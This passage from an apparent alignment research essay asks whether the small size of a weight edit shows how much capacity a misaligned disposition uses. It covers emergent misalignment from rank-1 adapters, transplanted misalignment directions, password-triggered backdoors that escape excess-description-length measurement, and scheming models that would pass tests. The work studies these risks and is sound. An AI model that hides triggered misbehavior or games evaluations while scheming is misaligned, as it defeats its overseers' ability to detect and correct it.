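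In later work, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues found no separate region for safety in five Llama and Qwen models (*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025). They took the strongest directions of the weight change from alignment or safety training and measured how much of later updates lay in them. The share was about the same for training on harmful examples as for training on mathematics. Keeping only that part of an update preserved more of its effect than keeping a random part of equal size, whether the effect was better mathematics or more harmful answers. When they trained on a mixture of the two, removing those directions reduced both effects together.

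Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with general learning. They tested the main directions of a weight change, whereas Wei and colleagues searched for parts of the model that mattered for refusals and little else, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. But if a hidden disposition is entangled in the same way, the weight change may have no separate part whose size we could measure.

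### What the small edit leaves out

A rank-1 adapter that causes broad misalignment need not contain much information about how to misbehave. Adding the misalignment direction to the original chat model's internal state, without any fine-tuning, caused misalignment in up to 50 percent of its answers. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, took a similar direction from one Qwen2.5-32B model and added it to another that shared only its pre-training. Misaligned answers rose to 2.8 percent, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions. So the base model already had at least part of the mechanism that produces misaligned answers, and the adapter's size doesn't measure that part.

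For the capacity argument, it matters whether the model would need that machinery anyway, for instance to write convincing villains. If so, removing the disposition would free almost no capacity, and the size of the edit is the right figure to use. If some of the machinery serves only the disposition, removing it would free more capacity than the edit takes up. We can't tell which is the case from the size of the edit.

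An implanted trait may also differ from one that arises in training. Emergently misaligned models misbehave openly on ordinary questions, so researchers can count their misaligned answers, whereas a scheming model would try to pass the same test. Even for openly misaligned models, the rate of misaligned answers depends on the training method. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 3.4 percent of the time with a rank-32 adapter and 0.3 percent with full fine-tuning.

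Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice did cause broad misalignment, in about 19 percent of answers. When Drake and Eberstadt steered the model away from the misalignment direction during training, the rate rose to about 28 percent. Steering away from random directions did not raise it. So a direction can be enough to produce a trait without being necessary for training to produce it, and a trait that arises under full fine-tuning may have a very different footprint from that of the smallest adapter that imitates it.

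### Dispositions with a rare trigger

Excess description length (EDL) measures what a model absorbs during training, but a hidden disposition may barely affect it. EDL depends on average loss, and a rule that applies only to rare inputs changes that average very little. Donoway and colleagues therefore warn that a low EDL can accompany a large improvement on some subset of inputs.

Suppose someone trains a model to misbehave only when it sees a random 64-bit password. Any description of the edit takes about 64 bits, because the edit determines the password. The model's predictions stay the same on inputs without the password, so the behavior adds nothing to an EDL measured on those inputs. Measuring EDL on inputs with the password could reveal the behavior, but the experimenter would have to know the password.

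A scheming disposition that arose in ordinary training would be even harder to measure this way. The training labels would show only good behavior, so the hidden behavior would have no labels whose codelength could fall.

Ordinary training would also put little direct pressure on the password behavior, since the password never appears and the misbehavior never lowers the reward. The behavior would use only 64 bits of capacity and whatever computation the model needs to check for the password. In this case, the capacity argument is right that pressure from capacity would be weak.

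### How easily training reaches the disposition

Despite these problems, a small edit is evidence that a disposition is easy to reach from a particular base model. It shows that the base model is close, by the metric used, to one that misbehaves. The size of the edit doesn't count mechanisms the base model already has, but this doesn't weaken the point, because further training also starts with those mechanisms in place.

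The training results are stronger evidence that a hidden disposition is easy to train into a model than the size of the adapter is, because a small edit may exist that ordinary training would never find. With a rank-1 adapter, as few as five different examples of bad medical advice, repeated many times, sometimes caused general misalignment. The narrow solution also turned into the general one without any new data that required broad misbehavior.

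Whether a small footprint is evidence of a higher risk of misalignment depends on how easily training can reach other dispositions. If a few examples can also make the same model more honest or more cautious, a small footprint doesn't favor misalignment. Training could also favor a much rarer kind of goal if it consistently earned more reward. Carlsmith imagines that goals leading to scheming outnumber the others by 2^100 to one. If each training step can halve the remaining possibilities, 100 extra steps would be enough to overcome those odds, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps.
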